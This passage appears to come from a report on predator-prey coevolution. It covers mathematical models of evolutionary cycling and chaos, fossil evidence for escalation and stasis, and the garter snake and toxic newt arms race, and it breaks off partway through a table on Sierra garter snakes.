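Dieckmann, Law and Marrow (1995), in *Evolutionary cycling in predator-prey interactions*, tested whether the cycles depended on simplifying assumptions. The equations treat evolution as smooth and allow only one type of each species at a time. The cycles persisted in simulations with random mutations, chance deaths and several types present at once, though their length varied. But if mutations are large compared with the cycle, random changes hide it.

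### Efficient predators, extinct predators

The outcome depends on harvesting efficiency as well as speed. Predators with an efficiency below 0.05 can't persist in this model because even the most favourable prey population gives them too little food. *Models and Data on Plant-Enemy Coevolution* (Bergelson, Dwyer and Emerson, 2001) lists the other thresholds. Between 0.05 and 0.098, both species settle. Between 0.098 and 0.148, they cycle if the prey evolve fast enough. Above 0.148, there are two stable equilibria, and the starting sizes determine which one the pair reaches.

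When efficiency is low, predators are few, and prey gain less from avoiding them than they lose to the extra crowding. At an efficiency of 0.08, for instance, the mutant of size 0.55 dies out among residents of size 0.5. Highly efficient predators keep the prey so scarce that crowding hardly matters, so the prey can stay unusually large or unusually small, while the predators' size stops only part of the way towards theirs. Cycles occur at intermediate efficiencies, where predation is strong enough to drive the prey away from a size of 0.5 and crowding is strong enough to help bring them back.

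With other settings, the prey evolve to a size at which the predators cannot catch enough to live on, and the predators go extinct. The predators evolve more slowly as they become rarer, because P appears in the equation for their speed of evolution, so adaptation is less likely to save them. The predators cannot eat the prey to extinction in this model, because predator numbers fall when prey are scarce. Dieckmann compares the three outcomes (settling, extinction and cycling) with the endings that Dawkins and Krebs proposed for arms races.

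The original model has no limit on how fast a predator can eat. *Bifurcation Analysis of a Prey-Predator Coevolution Model* (Dercole, Irisson and Rinaldi, 2003) adds one by including the time a predator needs to handle and digest each prey. Cycles still occur at intermediate efficiency and with fast-evolving prey, but longer handling times make them less likely. Some settings have two stable equilibria and a stable cycle at once. The traits of one predator-prey pair can therefore settle while those of another pair with identical ecology cycle, only because their ancestors had different traits.

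Dercole and colleagues also found that a gradual fall in efficiency can shrink a cycle smoothly to a point, while a gradual rise can end it abruptly. After a smooth ending, the prey may split into two types, one on each side of the equilibrium, because mutants on both sides can invade. Dercole and colleagues thought the biological value of these findings "rather limited", since they came from one specific model.

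### Many genes

Marrow and colleagues assumed clones that differ by single mutations, but traits often depend on many genes that sex reshuffles in every generation. In the standard equation for such traits, the average trait changes at a rate equal to its heritable variation multiplied by the selection derivative. Only the first factor differs from the body-size model. More heritable variation speeds up evolution, as more frequent or larger mutations do in clones.

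Cycles also occur in these models. Gavrilets (1997), in *Coevolutionary Chase in Exploiter–Victim Systems with Polygenic Characters*, studied a trait that affects encounters most strongly when the two species match. Stabilising selection, which favours an intermediate value, also acts on the trait in both species. In most cases the traits cycled if two conditions held:

- The victim had more at stake, more heritable variation, or both.
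- Stabilising selection was stronger on the victim than on the exploiter.

The first condition lets the victim escape, as fast evolution does in the body-size model. The reason for the second is less obvious, since stabilising selection works against escape. It probably matters because a victim under weak stabilising selection could settle at a trait value so extreme that the exploiter would lose too much fitness by following. Strong stabilising selection makes the victim turn back, and the chase can then start again in the other direction.

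Gavrilets's result was a counterexample to claims that continuously varying traits could not support arms races or Red Queen dynamics. But the standard equation usually assumes that heritable variation stays constant, although selection can use it up and mutation can replenish it. Nuismer, Doebeli and Browning (2005), in *The Coevolutionary Dynamics of Antagonistic Interactions Mediated by Quantitative Traits*, let the variation evolve and found that cycles could occur even without stabilising selection, depending on the strength of selection, the number of genes and the mutation rates. Kopp and Gavrilets (2006), in *Multilocus Genetics and the Coevolution of Quantitative Traits*, also found that having more genes tends to destabilise the average traits. The cycles therefore don't seem to be an artefact of the simpler genetic assumptions.

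### When larger traits win

Cycles are harder to picture if the larger trait always has the advantage. Nuismer and colleagues analysed such trait-difference interactions in 2007 and found cycles only when stabilising selection acted on the traits and the selection that the species exerted on each other exceeded a threshold.

Take a poison and resistance to it, and let x be the predators' resistance and y the prey's toxicity. Measure each from the value it would have if the other species were absent. The chance of a capture rises with x − y along an S-shaped curve, whose steepness at the current difference is C′. Let B_x and B_y be the stakes for predators and prey, and S_x and S_y the strength of stabilising selection on them. Both species are at equilibrium when

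B_x·C′ = S_x·x and B_y·C′ = S_y·y.

Dividing one equation by the other gives

x/y = (B_x/S_x)/(B_y/S_y).

If the stakes are equal but stabilising selection is twice as strong on the prey, the predators' trait rises twice as far as the prey's. Nuismer and colleagues also concluded from their models that there is no reason to expect the traits of interacting species to match. Predators whose resistance far exceeds the toxicity of their prey may have been at equilibrium for a very long time.

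Such an equilibrium can also be unstable. Suppose the predators are some way behind the prey at equilibrium and then catch up slightly. The contest becomes closer, and on an S-shaped curve this makes further resistance more valuable to the predators. Their resistance rises, and so does the prey's toxicity, because it now makes more difference. But if the prey get far enough ahead, a little more resistance no longer helps the predators, and stabilising selection lowers it again. The prey then have little use for their extra toxicity, so it also falls, until the predators are close enough to benefit from more resistance and the escalation begins again.

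Bergelson and colleagues describe one such model, by Sasaki and Godfray. Parasitoids are insects whose larvae develop inside other insects, and some hosts can kill parasitoid eggs by enclosing them in a capsule. A host's chance of success depends on how far its resistance exceeds the parasitoid's ability to overcome it, and each trait lowers fitness in other ways. Both traits oscillate between low and high values, even though neither species benefits from matching the other's trait.

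Bergelson and colleagues note that some theorists have called such cycles arms races because the traits escalate part of the time. This report classes them as stalls.

These models depend on stabilising selection or on costs with a suitable shape. Bergelson and colleagues compared the assumed costs with data on nine plant characters, plotting fitness without enemies against resistance. Fitness generally fell as resistance rose, and in three cases an intermediate level of resistance seemed best, much as stabilising selection requires. But the curves often fitted the data poorly, so the data support these assumptions only modestly.

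### Which species has to be fast?

In the body-size model, fast-evolving prey cause cycles and fast-evolving predators prevent them. But in Mougi's model of one predator and two prey, with a trait-difference interaction and very slow predator evolution, faster prey evolution tended to stabilise an otherwise unstable system.

The equations for poison and resistance suggest one reason. At an unstable equilibrium, the species that is behind gains more from each further improvement as it catches up, so its own evolution carries it away from the equilibrium. If it evolves fast, the traits can cycle. The species that is ahead gains less from each further improvement, so fast evolution by that species has a stabilizing effect. In the body-size model, the prey's own evolution carries them away from the equilibrium.

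Changes in population size may also contribute to the difference. In the body-size model, population sizes settle into balance before each new mutant appears. In Mougi's model, they can boom and crash without evolution, and fast evolution in the prey can dampen these swings.

### A third species and chaos

A limit cycle is predictable because each round repeats the last. Dercole, Ferriere and Rinaldi (2010), in *Chaotic Red Queen coevolution in three-species food chains*, found that this predictability can disappear when a third species is added. They took the body-size model with settings that produce cycles and added a superpredator that eats the predator. Both feeding links depended on trait matching, and all three species evolved. The populations always settled into equilibrium between mutations, so booms and crashes could not have caused any irregularity in the traits.

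Dercole and colleagues then raised the mutation rate of the prey. At first the traits of the prey, predator and superpredator all settled. At a higher rate they entered a small cycle, and as the rate rose further, the pattern repeated only after two rounds, then four, then eight. Each doubling took a smaller increase in the mutation rate than the last, and beyond the doublings the traits never exactly repeated. This behaviour is called chaos. The equations contain no randomness, but tiny differences at the start grow until prediction fails. In the example they measured, such differences grew at a rate of about 0.0081 per unit of evolutionary time, which doubles them roughly every 85 units. The prey and predator traits were only slightly irregular, and the superpredator's varied the most.

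Chaotic traits stay within limits, so this is still a stall, but chaos makes differences between places harder to interpret. Suppose several identical, isolated lakes contain the same three species, and the animals differ very slightly from lake to lake at the start. The lakes stay similar if the traits cycle regularly, but become permanently different if the traits change chaotically. Predators might then far outmatch their prey in one lake and not in the next, even though the climate and the disadvantages of each trait are the same in both.

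It is unclear how common such chaos would be. Dercole and colleagues left open whether it also arises when the larger trait wins, as happens in many real contests. They also doubted that it makes sense to ask whether a particular natural system is chaotic, and instead proposed testing how quickly predictions fail in coevolving microbes.

The table lists the main outcomes with the assumptions that produce them. The harvesting efficiency figures apply only to the body-size model with the settings given above.

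| Outcome | What wins an encounter | Other assumptions | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless escalation | Larger trait | No costs and no stabilising selection | Week and Nuismer |
| Equilibrium | Larger trait | Costs for both species, with suitable cost curves | Zu and colleagues |
| Equilibrium | Matching | Efficiency of 0.05 to 0.098, or 0.11 with predators that evolve ten times as fast as prey | Marrow and colleagues |
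| One of two equilibria | Matching | Efficiency above 0.148 | Dieckmann and colleagues |
| Cycle | Matching | Efficiency of 0.098 to 0.148 and fast-evolving prey | Dieckmann and colleagues |
| Cycle | Larger trait | Strong mutual selection and stabilising selection | Nuismer and colleagues |
| Chaos | Matching | Three species in a food chain and fast-mutating prey | Dercole and colleagues |
| Extinction of the predator | Matching | Prey evolve to a size that cannot support predators | Dieckmann and colleagues |

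## The fossil record: escalation, one-sided change and long stasis

In the models, predators and prey can escalate, settle or cycle, depending on the drawbacks of their traits, their numbers and what determines who wins an encounter. Fossils can help show which of these happened over millions of years, but only for traits preserved in hard parts. Much of the evidence comes from seashells, because some predators drill through the shell to reach the animal inside, and the hole often survives with the shell.

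### Vermeij's escalation hypothesis

In *A Historical Conspiracy* (2011), the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij describes trying to clean the shells of tropical Pacific snails in 1968. Many of the animals had withdrawn so far behind a small or narrow opening that he couldn't get them out even with a needle. After observing the snails' predators, he interpreted these openings as defences, along with the ribs and knobs on the shells and the rigid doors that some snails close behind them.

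A few years later Vermeij noticed that fossil snails more than 200 million years old had no slippery surfaces, long narrow openings or thickened rims. Weakly built shells became more common the further back he looked. Loosely coiled shells, for example, were normal in tropical seas of the Paleozoic era, which ended about 252 million years ago, but today they occur mainly where shell-breaking predators are rare. He proposed that shelled animals and their predators had escalated.

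Vermeij uses "escalation" to mean something broader than an arms race between two species. Dietl and Kelley (2002), in *The Fossil Record of Predator-Prey Arms Races*, define it as evolution driven by enemies, whereas coevolution has to be mutual. Suppose a clam evolves a thicker shell because crabs crush it, while the crabs evolve stronger claws because they fight other crabs. Shells and claws both become more extreme, but the crabs are not responding to the clams, so there is no arms race between them. Dietl and Kelley note that dangerous prey matter more in this scheme, because a predator that risks injury from its prey is under selection to respond to them.

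Vermeij (2002), in *Evolution in the Consumer Age*, argues that predators have the advantage in the long run, especially in their senses, their movement and the force they can apply. Prey gain the advantage only in passive defences, such as armour, poison and large size. Species that remain highly vulnerable survive only where they rarely meet predators. Defences can evolve because many attacks fail; a slightly thicker shell would not improve survival if every attack succeeded.

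Vermeij thinks escalation came in episodes rather than continuously, as the food supply in the sea generally increased. Vermeij and Roopnarine found that all the species in a three-species game kept adapting in only a very small minority of possible outcomes. Vermeij's hypothesis is therefore compatible with long periods of little change, which makes it more plausible but also harder to test. Dietl (2015), in *Evaluating the Strength of Escalation as a Research Program*, notes that some tests have supported the specific hypotheses derived from it and others have not.

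### Thicker armour in the Cambrian

The oldest known candidate for an arms race between a particular prey species and its predator dates from about 517 million years ago, early in the Cambrian period, when animals with hard parts were rapidly diversifying. Bicknell, Campione and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive responses in Cambrian predator and prey highlight the arms race*, examined a large sample of sclerites, or hard pieces of armour, from *Lapworthella fasciculata*. This small marine animal was distantly related to the two-shelled brachiopods. The sclerites came from a series of rock layers in South Australia.

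More than 200 of the sclerites have holes that a predator probably made. These sclerites range from slightly larger than a grain of sand to slightly smaller than an apple seed (American Museum of Natural History, *Study Reveals Oldest-Known Evolutionary "Arms Race"*, 2025). The predator is unknown, but was most likely a soft-bodied mollusc or worm.

Bicknell and colleagues found that holes became more common over time, and that sclerites tended to be thicker when holes were more common. According to ScienceAlert, the armour thickened after a bout of hole-punching, and the share of sclerites with holes then fell. The share later peaked at almost 4 per cent, the armour thickened again, and the share dropped to about 2 per cent. These percentages may understate the danger, because one animal probably carried many sclerites and a single hole could have killed it.

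This is fairly good evidence that the prey responded to predation. The evidence that the predator responded to the prey is weaker, because nobody has found the predator. Cosmos, in *Evidence of a 517-million-year-old "arms race" in the ocean* (2025), reports that the holes stayed the same width, so the predator probably did not get bigger. Bicknell and colleagues infer that it got better at piercing armour, because holes became more common even as the armour thickened. But that would also happen if there were more predators, or if they had less other food.

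*Enduring evolutionary embellishment of cloudinids in the Cambrian* describes another early example, a group of animals that lived in tubes of nested funnels or cups. Their tube walls thickened markedly relative to the openings between the end of the Ediacaran, the period before the Cambrian, and the earliest Cambrian. Rising predation is a reasonable explanation, but again the measurements are all of prey.

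### Half a billion years of drill holes

The width of a drill hole roughly indicates the size of the predator that made it. In *Increase in predator-prey size ratios throughout the Phanerozoic history of marine ecosystems*, Klompmaker, Kowalewski and colleagues (2017) compiled 556 measurements of living drillers and their holes, covering 14 families that included snails, roundworms and single-celled organisms. Across all of them, larger drillers made wider holes.

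Klompmaker and colleagues compiled data on 6,943 drilled shells of molluscs and brachiopods. The median hole width increased from 0.35 millimetres in the Ordovician period, which began about 485 million years ago, to 3.25 millimetres in the Quaternary, the most recent 2.6 million years. If hole width was related to body length in the past as it is in living drillers, the length of a typical driller increased from about 5 millimetres to about 5 centimetres. The drilled prey showed no trend in size.

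Relative to the shell, the hole became 67 times larger in area, or about eight times larger in length.

To see whether these changes had a direction, Klompmaker and colleagues compared three models:

- a directional trend
- a random walk, in which increases and decreases are equally likely
- stasis, in which a trait varies around a constant average

Stasis best fitted prey size, a directional trend best fitted the size ratio, and a random walk best fitted hole width alone. The drillers did get larger, but their growth by itself is not strong evidence of a sustained push in one direction.

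Several checks support the trend in the ratio. Brachiopods dominate the older samples and molluscs the younger ones, but this shift is unlikely to explain the trend, because the two groups' ratios do not differ significantly where both occur in the same collection. The trend also remained when Klompmaker and colleagues excluded holes that parasites might have made.

Klompmaker and colleagues suggest that drillers grew because food became more abundant and more nutritious, since a mollusc contains more flesh than a brachiopod of similar size, and because predators increasingly ate one another. Neither explanation requires drillers to respond to better-defended prey. A growing share of the prey could move about or lived buried in the seabed, which may have been a response to the drillers. Prey may also have evolved thicker shells, which measurements of size would miss. In the Science News article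 *Ancient attack marks show ocean predators got scarier*, Kowalewski calls the trend "the rise of the bullies". The trend supports Vermeij's view of escalation well, but it doesn't show an arms race between drillers and their prey.

### Defences that came before the attack

If a defence evolved in response to a predator, it should not be much older than the predator's attacks. Many sea urchins burrow, and biologists have often interpreted burrowing as a defence. Helmet snails are the only predators known to drill sea urchins. *An asynchronous Mesozoic marine revolution* (Petsios, Portell and colleagues, 2021) compared the history of burrowing with drill holes in 34,823 sea urchins from 263 populations, dating from the Jurassic to the recent past.

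Burrowing urchins began to diversify between 154 and 142 million years ago. In the best-fitting model, drilling remained rare until about 45 million years ago and then became more common until about 31 million years ago. Helmet snails had diversified shortly before this increase, which supports the idea that the snails drilled the holes. The urchins had therefore begun burrowing about 100 million years before drilling became a serious danger. Petsios and colleagues conclude that the later increase in drilling probably caused no coevolutionary or escalatory response.

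Even after the increase, most populations had few drill holes or none. Of the 321 holes in the specimens that Petsios and colleagues surveyed themselves, only 11 were incomplete. This suggests that snails nearly always finished the holes they started, so a slightly thicker shell might have made little difference. Urchins may have burrowed to escape other predators, such as fish that crush their prey and leave no drill holes.

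The timing in mammals also fits poorly with the idea that long legs evolved through an arms race between wolf-like predators and hoofed prey. In 1983 the palaeontologist Robert Bakker compared the limbs of hunters and hoofed prey and argued that the hunters had lagged behind. Hoofed mammals had long legs, similar to those of living runners, some 20 million years before predators built like wolves for long pursuits appeared.

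The usual measure of a running limb is the length of the metatarsal, a long bone in the foot, divided by that of the femur, the thigh bone. Working with Christine Janis, Garland (1993), in *Does metatarsal/femur ratio predict maximal running speed in cursorial mammals?*, tested this measure on 49 living species. Some of the data are surprising:

| Species | Metatarsal/femur ratio | Top speed (km/h) |
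|---|---|---|
| Grey wolf | 0.44 | 64 |
| White-tailed deer | 1.00 | 64 |
| Cheetah | 0.44 | 110 |
| Thomson's gazelle | 1.14 | 81 |
| Lion | 0.35 | 59 |
| Giraffe | 1.42 | 60 |

Hoofed mammals generally have higher ratios than carnivores without being faster. The deer's ratio is more than twice the wolf's, but the two have the same top speed. The giraffe has the highest ratio in the sample and is barely faster than a lion.

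Related species tend to share both limb shape and speed, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. Garland and Janis therefore compared each species or group with its closest relatives in the sample. The ratio predicted speed across all 49 species, but not among the 32 most specialised runners. Hind limb length, corrected for body size, still predicted speed in those runners, though it explained only 16 per cent of the variation. The speeds came from many sources of uneven quality, which would tend to hide a real relationship.

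Fossil limb proportions are therefore a poor guide to whether predator or prey would have won a chase. Hoofed mammals may have evolved long legs because these reduced the energy needed to travel as the climate changed, in which case the predators were not lagging behind in an arms race.

The evidence from brain size is also contested. In 1973 the psychologist Harry Jerison compared brain size, corrected for body size, in fossil carnivores and hoofed mammals. Relative brain size appeared to increase over time in both groups, with the carnivores staying ahead, as one might expect from an arms race in intelligence. Leonard Radinsky challenged this in 1978 and found no consistent lead for the carnivores.

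The correction for body size can also mislead. Ornella Bertrand and colleagues found in 2022 that the relative brain size of mammals initially fell after the mass extinction that ended the age of dinosaurs, because their bodies grew faster than their brains. A change in relative brain size may therefore be mainly due to a change in body size. Even a real increase in both predators and prey would not show that hunting caused it, since brains have many uses besides catching prey and escaping predators.

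### Species that hardly change

Most fossil species show no lasting trend. In 1972 the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould made this pattern, called stasis, a central part of their theory of punctuated equilibria. The traits of a species in stasis still fluctuate, but within about the same range seen among its populations in different places at any one time.

In 2007 the palaeontologist Gene Hunt fitted models of directional change, random walks and stasis to more than 250 series of fossil measurements. Directional change fitted best in only 5 per cent of them. A later analysis, which allowed for sudden shifts and other complications, found stasis in 63 per cent of lineages at some point in their history. Many of the traits in these studies may have had nothing to do with predators. Still, if arms races commonly kept traits moving in one direction for millions of years,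 we would expect directional change to be more common in the fossil record.

Two species can coevolve without leaving parallel trends in their fossils. In the models of costs and cycling, both species would show stasis if they were at an evolutionary equilibrium or if their traits cycled within narrow limits. Biologists used to expect coevolution to leave parallel trends, and Gould treated the lack of trends as a sign that ecology mattered little to long-term evolution. That conclusion doesn't follow, because coevolution can also produce stasis.

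A common explanation for stasis is stabilising selection. But climates and habitats change, so the best value of a trait should change too. One answer is that relationships between species may last much longer than any one climate, and that predators and competitors keep traits within limits.

Some palaeontologists have recently favoured a more specific explanation, coevolutionary alternation, which the ecologist John Thompson proposed in the 1990s. It requires a predator with at least two prey species and works as follows:

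1. Selection favours predators that prefer the less defended prey.
2. That prey species evolves better defences, while the other, which predators now mostly ignore, loses defences that cost more than they are worth.
3. Selection then favours predators that prefer the other species, and the process starts again with the roles of the prey reversed.

The loss of defences resembles what happened to the resident prey in Mougi's model, except that here the predator later comes back. Alternation can also happen at different times in different places, which would keep the species as a whole unchanged. A clam might have shells 4 millimetres thick in one bay, where snails have been attacking it, and 2 millimetres thick in another, where the snails have been eating something else. If the two populations are equally large, the average is 3 millimetres. Thousands of years later the thicknesses in the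 two bays may have swapped, but the average would still be 3 millimetres.

The hypothesis predicts that prey defences and predator preferences will differ from place to place, and that a species will be gaining defences in some populations while losing them in others. Alternation can produce either stasis or escalation, depending on whether predators change their preferences faster than abandoned prey lose their defences. If predators change faster, each prey species starts the next round better defended than it started the last, and defences build up from one round to the next.

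Models with one predator and two prey species have shown that alternation can occur under a variety of conditions, but they included only one locality. They therefore did not test whether changes in different places cancel out. Few researchers have tested the hypothesis explicitly in living communities, though some of their results are consistent with it. For fossils there is so far only a plan for a test, which uses equations of this kind:

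dX₁ = −α₁(X₁ − X₂)dt + σ₁dB₁.

Here X₁ could be the thickness of a clam's shell and X₂ the intensity of attacks on it, both on a suitable scale. The number α₁ sets how fast thickness follows attacks, and the last term adds random change. A second equation would describe how attacks respond to thickness. If past attacks help predict later thickness, and past thickness helps predict later attacks, that would be evidence of influence in both directions.

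Testing for alternation requires at least three series of measurements at each site, two for the prey's defences and one for the predator's preference. Two sites therefore require at least six series, but the existing methods become slow with more than three. These methods also assume that the strength of each influence stays constant, although in alternation the attacks move from one prey species to another.

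The fossils are a bigger problem. The Miocene shells of Maryland are well preserved, abundant and easy to reach, and a researcher chose them in the 1970s to test for stasis. But many layers mix shells that accumulated over a long time, others contain few fossils, and the samples come from one side of Chesapeake Bay. One round of alternation might take thousands of years. If each layer mixed shells from a whole round, successive layers would have the same average, however much the shells had changed during the round.

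Stasis in an ordinary fossil sequence is therefore weak evidence for alternation, because stabilising selection would produce it too. To distinguish the two, researchers would need finely layered deposits of the same age in several places. The ratcheting version should be easier to detect, since mixing would not hide a steady rise unless the mixed layers covered most of it. Alternation could explain stasis only in traits that matter to predators or prey. Stasis also occurs in other traits, so alternation cannot be the whole explanation.

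### What fossils cannot show

It can be hard to tell whether a predator made a hole in a shell. *Drill Holes and Predation Traces versus Abrasion-Induced Artifacts Revealed by Tumbling Experiments* presents evidence that abrasion can leave holes that researchers might mistake for a predator's, which would make predation look more common than it was. Predators that crush their prey or swallow it whole may leave no recognisable trace, which would make predation look less common than it was.

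Many of the traits that decide an encounter between predator and prey do not fossilise. A clam shell rarely shows whether the clam tasted bad, and a snake's skeleton does not show whether the snake could survive a poison. Behaviour leaves only occasional traces, such as a burrow or the position of a drill hole. A lineage whose skeleton stayed the same for five million years could therefore have been in a chemical arms race throughout. A shell might also have thickened over that time without any change in the animal's predators.

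Working out which species caused the change is also difficult. Moon snails drill into clams, and many of the snails burrow. They diversified from the Cretaceous onwards, after many of their prey had begun living in the seabed. Klompmaker and colleagues point out that the snails may have coevolved with their burrowing prey, or may have burrowed to escape their own predators. The fossils would look much the same in either case. Dietl and Kelley recommend considering other species that could have affected both sides, and studying living relatives in detail to learn which enemies matter most to those relatives.

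Living animals also provide evidence of selection by prey on predators, the half of reciprocal selection that fossil drill holes don't reveal. A completed hole shows that a snail got through a clam's shell, but not whether snails that drilled slightly faster left more offspring, as they would have to for clams to drive the snails' evolution.

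## Wild populations: garter snakes and toxic newts

In western North America, common garter snakes (*Thamnophis sirtalis*) eat newts of the genus *Taricha*, whose skin contains the nerve poison tetrodotoxin. Some newts carry up to 14 milligrams, enough to kill 10 to 20 people. A snake that attacks too poisonous a newt may die, and the newt may escape, so each species can exert selection on the other. Researchers can measure the newts' toxicity and the snakes' resistance in living animals, which they cannot do with fossil drillers and their prey. In some places snakes and newts may still be escalating, while in others an arms race seems to have stopped.

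### How the poison works

Nerves and muscles depend on electrical pulses, which travel when sodium ions rush into a cell through proteins called sodium channels. Each channel has four similar parts arranged around a central pore. Tetrodotoxin plugs the outer end of the pore, so sodium can't enter and the pulses stop. A poisoned animal becomes paralyzed and usually dies because it can't breathe.

Sodium channels are long chains of amino acids, and in resistant snakes a few of those around the pore have been replaced, so the toxin binds less tightly. Gendreau, Hornsby and colleagues (2021), in *Gene Conversion Facilitates the Adaptive Evolution of Self-Resistance in Highly Toxic Newts*, report such changes in six of the common garter snake's nine sodium channel genes. The other three are active in the brain, which the toxin presumably doesn't reach. Channels in the heart and peripheral nerves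 became resistant first. The muscle channel became resistant last, and only in snakes that eat highly toxic amphibians.

Newts also have to resist their own poison. Gendreau and colleagues found that three of the six sodium channels in salamanders, the group that includes newts, were already partly resistant about 100 million years before toxic newts appeared. Garter snakes therefore did not cause the first steps toward this resistance.

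*Large‐effect mutations generate trade‐off between predatory and locomotor ability* (Hague, Toledo and colleagues, 2018) measured the toxin concentration that blocked half of the snakes' muscle channels, using channels produced in frog egg cells. The ancestral version was half blocked at 50 nanomolar, a version with one changed amino acid at 65, and the most resistant version from California, with four changes, at 13,000. Those four changes, in a chain of 1,875 amino acids, increased resistance 260-fold. This large escalation added no new part to the snake and required no new decision.

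### Where the snakes are ahead

Researchers measure a whole snake's resistance by timing it on a racetrack, injecting it with toxin and timing it again. Its resistance is the dose that halves its speed. Brodie, Ridenhour and Brodie (2002), in *The Evolutionary Response of Predators to Dangerous Prey*, tested more than 2,900 snakes from 40 populations and found that resistance varied more than a thousandfold. It was highest in two regions and had evolved independently in each.

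This variation fits ecologist John Thompson's geographic mosaic theory of coevolution. According to the theory, reciprocal selection is strong in some places, called hotspots, and weak or absent in others, called coldspots. Migration and chance also move traits around, so a population may have traits that don't suit its local enemies. Brodie and colleagues found little sign of such mismatches, but they had newt toxin measurements from only one region.

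Hanifin, Brodie and Brodie (2008) came to a different conclusion in *Phenotypic Mismatches Reveal Escape from Arms-Race Coevolution*. They measured toxin in 383 newts from 28 places across more than 2,000 kilometres, from British Columbia to southern California. Toxin and resistance tended to be high in the same places, but a correlation cannot show whether differences in either trait still affect survival. They therefore estimated what would happen if a typical adult female snake ate a local newt.

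If the toxin slows the snake to less than 15 per cent of its normal speed, the snake is helpless or dying and the newt escapes. If the snake keeps more than 85 per cent of its speed, the meal does it no harm and the newt dies. Between these limits, a little more toxin or resistance can change the outcome. A place is mismatched if all its newts fall on the same side of this range.

Suppose 1 milligram of swallowed toxin slows the local snakes to 85 per cent of their normal speed and 10 milligrams slows them to 15 per cent. If every newt carries between 0.2 and 0.8 milligrams, the snakes can safely eat any of them. A newt with 0.8 milligrams is no safer than one with 0.2, and a snake gains nothing from extra resistance, so reciprocal selection through the poison has stopped. It can continue if some newts carry 3 milligrams.

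Hanifin and colleagues found ten mismatches, and the snakes were ahead in all of them. But six of the ten provide little evidence that an arms race ever took place. The newts at these six sites averaged at most about 0.002 milligrams of toxin, and some had no detectable toxin. Halving the speed of the local snakes would take at least 0.1 milligrams, some fifty times as much. Garter snakes that have never lived with toxic newts can tolerate about that amount, so the snakes at these sites are ahead without having evolved any special resistance.

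At the other four sites (San Mateo, East Bay, Willow Creek and Omo in California), the newts are moderately to highly toxic and the snakes are the most resistant known. Both traits are far above their ancestral levels, yet the snakes can eat the newts without harm. Hanifin and colleagues infer that the two species escalated together until the snakes escaped from the arms race. Newts elsewhere are even more toxic, so these newts had probably not reached a physiological limit.

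The six low sites might also have had an arms race, after which the disadvantages of toxin and resistance brought both traits back down. Hanifin and colleagues think this unlikely because they would expect mismatches at intermediate levels if the traits were still declining in some populations, and they found none. But if the decline were fast, a survey of 28 sites could easily miss it.

Extreme traits are therefore a poor guide to where coevolution is happening now. On Vancouver Island, newts have little toxin and snakes have little resistance, but toxicity and resistance are matched closely enough for reciprocal selection to continue. At Omo, both traits are high and reciprocal selection has apparently stopped.

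The number of mismatches is less certain than the general pattern. Hanifin and colleagues sampled as few as two newts at some sites. A sample that small could easily miss the most toxic animals, making a site look more mismatched than it is. They also predicted outcomes from the snakes' responses to measured doses of toxin, rather than counting which snakes and newts survived.

The life-dinner principle suggests that the prey should be ahead, but selection on the snakes may be unusually strong because a snake that eats a toxic newt risks its life as well as a meal.

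### Escape by a large mutation

The way resistance evolves may also explain why the snakes are ahead. Suppose that 1 milligram of toxin begins to slow the snakes, as in the example, and that the newts carry between 0.2 and 3 milligrams. If the snakes' resistance rises in small steps, the most toxic newts will still survive more often than the others, and toxin levels can rise in response.

If a mutation then spreads that lets snakes eat 50 milligrams of toxin without harm, a newt with 4 milligrams will die as surely as one with 0.2, so the snakes no longer select for more toxin. A newt would need more than ten times as much toxin as any of its neighbours to harm these snakes, so newts can't respond to them in small steps. They could still become more toxic if other predators selected for it. One large mutation in the snakes can therefore stop an arms race that many small ones would have continued.

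Hanifin and colleagues attributed the extreme resistance at Willow Creek to a single changed amino acid. Hague and colleagues later found that the most resistant channel in California has four changes, and that the first to evolve increases resistance by only about a third, so the snakes may have needed several steps. But one of the other changes removes an electrical charge that interacts with the toxin, so a single step could still have contributed much of the increase.

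Theory suggests that such an escape might not last. *Long‐term evolutionary conflict, Sisyphean arms races, and power in Fisher's geometric model* describes a model in which larger mutations give one side an advantage, but neither side wins outright. The side that falls behind is further from its optimum, so more of its possible mutations are beneficial and it starts to catch up. The newts may not be able to do this, because a small increase in toxicity doesn't benefit them until they are toxic enough to affect the snakes again.

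It is also unclear how many other arms races could end this way. *The Genetic Architecture of Venom Resistance* points out that this race involves one toxin and a few channels, whereas most traits that affect interactions between species depend on many genes. A single mutation is unlikely to change such a trait greatly, for example by doubling a gazelle's speed.

### Do the newts respond to the snakes?

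An arms race requires newts to become more toxic because snakes became more resistant. Hague, Stokes and colleagues (*The geographic mosaic of arms race coevolution*, 2020) looked for signs of this at nine sites along the coast of Washington and Oregon. They measured toxin in the newts and resistance in the snakes. They also determined how closely related the populations of each species were, using thousands of DNA markers that selection probably does not affect.

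The snakes and newts were not mismatched at any of the nine sites, although the average snake was somewhat ahead of the average newt at all of them. The snakes seemed to have adapted to the newts. Newt toxin levels accounted for about half of the variation in snake resistance, and relatedness among the snakes did not explain that variation. Relatedness among newt populations was the best predictor of their toxin levels, accounting for about 82 per cent of the variation. Once Hague and colleagues controlled for this relatedness, snake resistance explained no significant further variation in toxin levels.

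The same difference between newts and snakes appears along the 611-kilometre transect. The midpoints of the changes in newt toxin and in the newts' general genetics were only 19 kilometres apart, while those for snake resistance and the snakes' general genetics were 310 kilometres apart.

This weakens the usual argument from matching traits. If newts in one place became more toxic for reasons unrelated to snakes, and the snakes then adapted, toxin and resistance would still match. Only the snakes would have responded to the other species, as the clams did to the crabs in the earlier example.

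Newts may still evolve in response to snakes despite this result. Snakes might select for toxic newts in central Oregon, and migration could then spread the genes for toxicity to neighbouring populations, so that toxin levels followed relatedness. Hague and colleagues favour a similar explanation, and still think that an arms race produced the extreme traits in the hotspots. Many genes may contribute to making the toxin, so migration could dilute newt toxicity more easily than snake resistance. Climate may also affect toxin levels, but climate, relatedness and toxin levels all change from north to south, so data from nine sites along one coast cannot separate the effects of climate and relatedness well.

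Hague and colleagues left out California, where several species of toxic newt live alongside several species of resistant snake. The four sites where an arms race seems to have stopped are all in California, so the newts at those sites may not have responded to common garter snakes in particular. Another species of snake may also still be selecting for more toxin.

### A second snake

A different species of snake offers a partial repeat of the natural experiment. The Sierra garter snake (*Thamnophis couchii*) evolved its resistance independently and eats three species of newt in the mountains of California. Reimche, Brodie and colleagues (2020), in *The geographic mosaic in parallel*, compared snakes and newts from nine river basins and other watersheds. Five of them, from north to south, show the pattern:

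| Watershed | Average toxin per newt (mg) | Range among newts (mg) | Average dose that halves a snake's speed (mg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honey Eagle Lakes | 0.14 | 0.01–0.31 | 0.11 |
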